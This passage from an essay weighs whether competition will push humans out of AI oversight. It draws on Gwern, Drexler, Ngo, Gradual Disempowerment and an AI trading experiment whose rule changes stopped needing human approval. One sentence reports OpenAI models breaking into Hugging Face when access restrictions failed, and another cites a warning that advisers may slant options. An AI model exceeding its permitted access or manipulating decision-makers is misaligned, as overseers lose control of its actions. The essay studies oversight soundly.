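| Online retail pricing | Hours or days | Often a dollar or two per item sold | Yes, for future sales | Pricing rules | The number of price changes |
| Software changes | A growing backlog | Usually small, occasionally enormous | Usually, but perhaps after the damage | Review of some changes | Volume and cheap AI reviewers |
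| Loans | Days or weeks | Thousands of dollars | Not easily, once the lender has paid | Underwriters at some lenders | Accuracy and wages favour removal, while some customers want a person |
| Medical decisions | Minutes to weeks | Up to a life | Often not | Diagnosis, treatment and refusals of care | Permanent harm, the law and patients' wishes |
| Mergers | Weeks or months | Up to billions of dollars | Rarely | Boards, shareholders and regulators | Review costs little compared with a mistake |

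## What these markets imply for bounded AI services and autonomous agents

In the fast sectors, people rarely approve individual actions, but they still set limits on what the machines can do. Writers on AI disagree about whether this arrangement will last. Some expect competition to push people out of the larger decisions too, until AI systems pursue broad goals on their own. Others expect firms to keep using bounded AI services and making the important choices themselves.

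### Gwern's case against AI that only advises

Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* responds to a proposal to make AI safe by building only "tool AIs", which answer questions and leave people to decide what to do with the answers. A tool AI might recommend a share for a person to buy, whereas an "agent AI" would buy the share itself. Gwern thinks agents will outcompete tools, partly because they are more profitable and partly because they learn better.

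The economic argument for removing the human approver is that the human is the slowest step. If a person causes half of the delay in a trading algorithm's decisions, then by Amdahl's law, speeding up everything else can at most double the algorithm's speed. A rival without an approver does not have this limit, so a firm may accept an AI system that is worse than a person in many respects if it is much faster or cheaper.

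People may also add less as the machines improve. Gwern's example is "advanced chess", in which each player uses a chess program. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players who weren't grandmasters did well by choosing among moves that several programs suggested. By about 2007, players increasingly won because their human opponents made mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. The players' main remaining job was to prepare openings before the game.

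Gwern attributes Knight Capital's loss to the same pressure. A high-frequency trading firm can't keep many people in its loops and stay profitable, so its staff struggle to find a fault before the losses mount. This explains why no person was approving Knight's trades, but not why the firm had no limit on its total exposure.

The argument about learning is that a program can learn better when it chooses its data, its settings or how long to compute, and Gwern collects many cases of this. For example, a program that has seen 99 pictures of dogs and one of a cat will be bad at recognising cats, and it will improve faster if it can ask for more pictures of cats. Gwern adds that an agent can always limit itself to giving answers, so with enough experience it should do at least as well as a tool.

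These points give firms little reason to grant an AI system wide powers. A system that chooses training pictures doesn't need permission to spend money. An agent that could limit itself to giving answers may not do so when it should, especially while it is still learning. In the break-even test, more freedom to act may raise the value of acting immediately, but it may also raise the error rate and the loss from each error.

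Gwern concedes that laws, unusual situations, and fears of rare disasters or of many systems failing together may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he expects the pressure to adopt them to remain.

### Drexler's distinction between tactics and strategy

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes a future in which AI can do practically any task, but as a collection of services instead of a single agent. Gwern lists the report as an argument that narrow tools will win economically, which makes the two writers seem further apart than they are. Drexler's services don't have to wait for human approval. He accepts that speed and quality favour direct machine control of "tactical" actions, such as missile guidance and financial trading.

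He thinks strategic decisions are different because they are less urgent, the stakes are higher, and people may disagree about what counts as a good result. His main argument is that an AI system able to make an excellent decision can also suggest several excellent options. People can then choose among them and still benefit from the system's ability.

Suppose an airline is ordering aircraft for delivery in five years. An AI system compares thousands of possible fleets in a minute and offers the directors three: the cheapest, the least polluting, and one that keeps more rural routes open. The directors take a month to choose. A rival that lets its AI system order at once might get an earlier place in the manufacturer's queue, but a month's delay matters much less to the airline than a microsecond's delay does to a trader racing to trade on a stale quote.

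Drexler also points out that a slow choice of strategy can allow a fast response. American nuclear strategy, which planners have revised over decades, provides for swift counterstrikes, so it is an example of policy-level control with very high stakes. He adds that in an emergency a leader could choose quickly from a menu of good options. He expects senior people to keep their authority unless someone more powerful removes them, because the risks grow and the benefits shrink as they hand over higher-level decisions.

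The fast sectors fit what he says about tactics, but the slower ones show a gap in what he says about strategy. Neither the car lenders nor the software company had to race anyone, yet the underwriters did poorly on accuracy and the code reviewers were overwhelmed by volume. A firm that has time for a human decision may still not pay for one, and the person may not improve the result.

Advanced chess is a problem for Drexler's argument, since players chose from machine-made options and eventually did more harm than good. But chess players agree on what it means to win, while the airline's directors may disagree about how much extra to pay to cut pollution, and a better calculation can't settle that. His argument is therefore stronger when people are choosing what they want than when they are predicting which option will work.

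Whoever writes the list of options can also influence the choice. Gwern cites the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's warning that a summary may leave out an important drawback or present an option too attractively. Drexler argues that developers can train an adviser to predict the results of following its advice without rewarding it for getting people to accept it. He also suggests using other AI systems to criticise each proposal, but acknowledges that competition may favour advisers whose messages are appealing for the wrong reasons.

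Ngo (2019) raises a further objection in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, where he argues that efficiency will remove people from strategy too. If one AI system gives advice and another carries it out, and a chief executive can't improve on either, the company no longer needs the chief executive. The separate systems may then merge into one with a goal such as "maximise shareholder value". Ngo reports that Drexler agrees this would be dangerous and considers it more relevant than other threats.

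Ngo also doubts that bounded services can compete with a unified agent. He argues that weak services are hard to combine into something competitive, and that powerful ones are hard to make safe individually. Many tasks draw on the same abilities, so one system that learns all the tasks may be more efficient than many systems that learn them separately.

For a chief executive, accuracy would matter more than speed or wages. Suppose a company makes $5 billion in profit a year and pays its chief executive $10 million. Poor judgement that cut profits by 1% would cost $50 million, five times the salary. The directors would have a strong reason to switch to an AI if they could tell that its judgement was better. But a company makes few large strategic decisions, and their results can take years to appear. Jansen and colleagues could compare underwriters with an algorithm on 140,000 loans, while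 the airline's directors may order a new fleet only twice in their careers. Good evidence for delegation will therefore probably come last for the decisions that Drexler wants people to keep, though directors may delegate without it.

### Losing influence one step at a time

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and government through many small handovers, even if no AI system seizes power and AI abilities never jump suddenly.

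They argue that the economy serves people now because firms need them both as customers and as employees. Consumers account for about 70% of spending in the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of national income. If AI systems did most of the work, people would earn a smaller share of income and firms would have less reason to please them. A government that lived on taxes from AI companies might also pay less attention to voters, as some governments with large oil revenues do.

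Competition pushes firms to rely less on people. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms with strict human oversight to be at a serious disadvantage, and perhaps unable to compete. They also expect firms to stop training people for work that AI may soon do. Five years after a bank stopped training fraud investigators, for example, few of its staff might be able to tell whether its software was right.

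In a scenario by Critch and Russell, companies speed up by automating their own work, and then by preferring to deal with other automated companies. Advertising already has a mild version of this. Google sends fewer bid requests to bidders that often miss its deadline, so a bidder that waited for human approval would lose most of its opportunities. But advertisers still bid because they hope a person will book a hotel room or buy a car. The auctions therefore show that machines can exclude slow human decisions from a market, but not that the market stops depending on human customers, which is the more worrying part of the scenario.

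In the most extreme version of the scenario, financial markets become too fast for people to take part. Parts of the stock market have been that fast for years, but pension funds that leave the timing of orders to software still decide what to buy, which matters most to their members.

Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight of critical decisions, but expect these to be mostly stopgaps. The more a rule costs, the more firms gain by evading it, and countries without such a rule may grow faster. The Indian central bank's decision to drop a one-hour delay that would have affected many ordinary transfers fits this prediction. Singapore's cooling-off periods fit it less well, because they have survived even though they also delay many honest customers.

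The paper also argues that losses of influence in different areas reinforce each other. Companies that profit from AI can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which helps them automate more. The EU's ten-second rule for instant payments shows a government removing time for human review, but the rule alone is not evidence that AI companies caused the change.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes the problem worse. He thinks the account treats technology as the main cause of social change and leaves out political conflict, organised resistance and people's changing views of AI. He uses the historian Roland's comparison of technology to an open door that people may choose not to go through.

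The fast sectors give the objection some support. Regulators added price bands after the Flash Crash, and after fraud grew, Britain gave banks more time to investigate payments. But where firms compete on speed, a firm that alone keeps human approval loses to its rivals, so an exchange or regulator has to require it of everyone.

Jedlička also somewhat overstates how passive people are in the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation, taxes and cultural resistance and say that intervention is still possible. They worry that resistance in one area will fail under pressure from the others. Many corrections in the fast sectors also followed obvious harm, such as a crash or a surge in fraud, and a slow loss of influence might never produce such a shock.

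Advertising is a more hopeful example. Advertisers' waste on made-for-advertising sites was nearly invisible, but they cut it after an audit added it up. Kulveit and colleagues propose similar measurements of human influence, including the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI systems and the amount these systems spend without supervision.

### Fast programs with narrow permissions

A program that snipes stale quotes acts without approval, but it can do very little. It may send and cancel orders for certain securities, within limits on price and quantity. It can't open a bank account, hire a lawyer or decide that the firm should invest in farmland. Acting quickly and having open-ended goals are different properties, and a system can have either one without the other:

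| System | Does a person approve each action? | What it may do | Its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quote-sniping program | No | Send and cancel orders within limits | Profit from one kind of price difference |
| Advertising bidder | No | Bid within a budget | Win responses for one campaign |
| Card fraud model | No | Score a payment for the bank's rules | Identify likely fraud |
| Laptop-isolation software | No | Disconnect a limited number of computers | Contain an intrusion |
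| Imaginary company manager | Yes, the directors do | Propose anything the company could legally do | Raise the company's value for decades |

The imaginary manager might be more worrying than the sniping program even if it took a week over each proposal, because nobody could list in advance what the manager might try.

In a race to trade, a system that stopped for open-ended reasoning about the firm's long-term aims would lose, so trading firms use simple programs at the moment of action. They may still want a more general AI system to design those programs, but a person has time to check the programs before the firm uses them.

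The prospect of better results can also create pressure for broader goals. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of YouTube, which once chose recommendations by predicting which video a viewer would watch next. YouTube then gave the system a broader goal, using reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system through rewards, to take account of how each recommendation affected later viewing. Nobody approved individual recommendations before or after the change. In a 2019 talk, the lead researcher called it YouTube's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

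A firm can also widen a system's permissions gradually. An advertiser might first let software choose bids, then move money between campaigns, select publishers, negotiate prices and finally propose next year's budget. If each permission saved $20,000 in wages, the advertiser might accept all five over several years. It might have refused them if they had been offered together at the start, because a mistake in choosing publishers could then also affect the negotiations and the budget. Kulveit and colleagues worry about this kind of gradual change. A firm could guard against it by reviewing all of a system's permissions together each time it adds one.

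Narrow permissions don't guarantee small losses, as Knight's router showed, and they only help if they are enforced. OpenAI's models had a bounded task when they broke into Hugging Face, but the restrictions on their internet access failed.

### Do people still understand the limits?

Policy-level control depends on people who know what the limits do, notice when they are wrong and can change them in time. The Citigroup staff who forgot a threshold they had raised and the advertisers who never counted their websites had the authority to change the limits, but they weren't looking at the information that would have given them a reason to.

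A small trading experiment went further and let an AI system change some of the rules. Zhang built AllPath, which used language models to manage simulated money at live market prices. It also kept a second account that copied his real investments but could not place orders. Zhang was the only operator and an author of the study, which covers 11 August to 2 October 2026.

Each of AllPath's strategies was a file with four parts. The *thesis* explained why the account should hold an investment. The *rules* gave conditions for buying and selling, such as selling a share if it fell below $170. The *authorisation* stated whether an order needed human approval, and the *status* stated whether the strategy was active. During market hours, an ordinary program checked prices against the rules every 15 to 60 minutes.

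After the market closed, a language model reviewed the day and could propose changes to the thesis and the rules. It could not place orders, give itself more authority or switch a strategy on or off. Before a change took effect, software checked that the proposal altered only the permitted parts, that its version number was higher, and that nobody had changed the file in the meantime.

For the first two and a half weeks, every proposal from this nightly review also needed Zhang's approval. He approved four and rejected two, after waits of 11 minutes to 80.7 hours, with a median of 8.8 hours. The longest wait included a weekend.

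One approved proposal repaired a limit that didn't work. A strategy for trading Nvidia shares was supposed to stop buying when they reached 12% of the account. A person had written this in the file as "less than 12" without realising that the software recorded percentages as decimals, so 12 meant 1,200% and the limit could never have stopped a purchase. The model found the error, and Zhang approved a repair with new limits of 16% and 20%.

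After computer chip shares had risen, Zhang rejected two proposals to buy them at prices closer to their current level. Both proposals passed every software check and had coherent explanations, but Zhang believed that the industry moved in cycles and that prices would fall again. He recorded this reason only later, and the study doesn't show whether he was right. Still, his rejections show that checking a proposal's form can't settle a disagreement about the market.

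From the evening of 27 August, Zhang let changes from the nightly review take effect without approval. Over the next five weeks AllPath applied 56 of them, each within about two minutes, and the software checks rejected none. On the account reviewed in both periods, changes came about two and a half times as often as before. Market conditions also changed, so the increase doesn't prove that removing approval encouraged more proposals.

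Every automatic change rewrote the thesis, and most also edited existing rules. Together they added 19 rules. Zhang later removed 11 of these, typically after eight days, through a chat system that still required his approval. Four of the 11 were copies of one rule that the model had added to four strategies on the same night, so the removals reflect at most eight separate decisions. He may also have removed some rules to reorganise a strategy, not because they were bad.

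Human review therefore continued, but mostly after the changes had taken effect. In eight days, about six of them trading days, the program could check a new rule roughly 40 to 160 times before Zhang removed it. With real money, the program might already have traded on that rule.

Zhang also set a loss limit. If the account fell too far below its highest value, proposed changes would again need human approval until he reset the system. The account never fell that far, so the experiment did not test the limit. Such a limit could also miss a dangerous rule that had not yet lost money. For instance, a rule that let one company grow to 40% of the account might make a profit for months before that company's shares collapsed.

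Some faults got past both the software checks and the loss limit. Four strategies were inactive for days, which left their protective sell rules switched off, but every screen showed the strategies as normal. Another time, the broker's computer replied without an order number and AllPath recorded the orders as sent. This used up five rules designed to act only once, even though no trade took place. Zhang found both problems himself. Approving more proposals would not have helped much if the screens showed him false information.

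### What AllPath can show about automating control

In the experiment, the model could rewrite one layer of policy, the trading rules, but Zhang kept control of its permissions, order caps and loss limit. A firm could later automate those controls too, so keeping a person in charge of "policy" means little unless the firm specifies which policies.

AllPath also delegated this layer under little time pressure. The American market is closed from 4 p.m. until 9:30 the next morning, so if the model made a proposal by midnight, a wait of 8.8 hours would end before trading resumed. Zhang considered a decision the next morning acceptable for this kind of change, although the delay was part of his reason for trying automatic approval.

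Individual orders needed faster approval. In a note to itself, the AI system attributed several poor prices to approval delays of about 20 to 120 minutes. One sale was meant to happen above $1,050 a share but went through at $1,038, about 1.1% below that level. In this one small system, waiting harmed tactical decisions more than strategic ones, as Drexler would expect, but the operator still automated some of the strategic ones.

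The study can't show that automatic changes were safer or more profitable. Zhang doesn't report the account's returns, and seven and a half weeks would be too short to judge them. Market conditions also differed between the two periods. Zhang had no real money at stake in the account, and was probably more interested in reading the model's changes than a busy fund manager would be.

A larger firm might still be able to afford to review such changes. At AllPath's later rate of about six changes a week per account, 500 accounts would produce about 3,100 changes a week. Spending ten minutes on each would occupy about 13 full-time employees. A firm could learn much more than Zhang did by randomly choosing which changes wait for approval, running both groups in the same market, and comparing losses, missed opportunities and rules that people later remove.

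### When pressure leads to delegation

Gwern is right that firms will always face some pressure to remove people, because reviewers must be paid and reviews take time. But where a reviewer saves more than the review costs, as with the online shop's $900 order, the firm that keeps the check has a competitive advantage.

A firm may keep a human check even when dropping it would be more profitable. The law may require the check, customers may insist on a person, or the firm may already earn enough without changing. In Brown and MacKay's model, the slower shop has no reason to catch up, which is a counterexample to any general rule that competition eliminates slower firms.

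Delegation can also happen without pressure, as it largely did in AllPath. Lohn warns that a government might also delegate because it wrongly fears that a rival already has. So when a firm automates a decision, that is weak evidence that competition forced it to.

To demonstrate the full chain, a researcher would need to find firms that once had human approvers, then show that removing them gave some firms an advantage and that the others followed or lost business. Stock trading comes closest, because computers took over work that people used to do. Advertising auctions and card payments may never have had approvers to remove, and the study of the software company doesn't show that rivals forced it to raise its output.

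Rare disasters make the effects of competition harder to judge. Suppose two firms each earn $10 million a year before paying for oversight. One spends $1 million a year on supervisors who prevent a disaster, while the other spends nothing and runs a 2% risk each year of a disaster that loses it $100 million. The supervisors are worth paying for, because they cost $1 million a year and prevent an average loss of $2 million. But the firm without them has about an 82% chance of getting through ten years without a disaster, and would then have earned $10 million more than its rival.

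Investors who looked only at those ten years would probably reward the wrong firm, the one without supervisors, and the other firm might dismiss its supervisors to keep up. An insurer that understood the risk could correct this by charging the unsupervised firm at least $2 million a year to cover the disaster. That firm would then save money by hiring supervisors.
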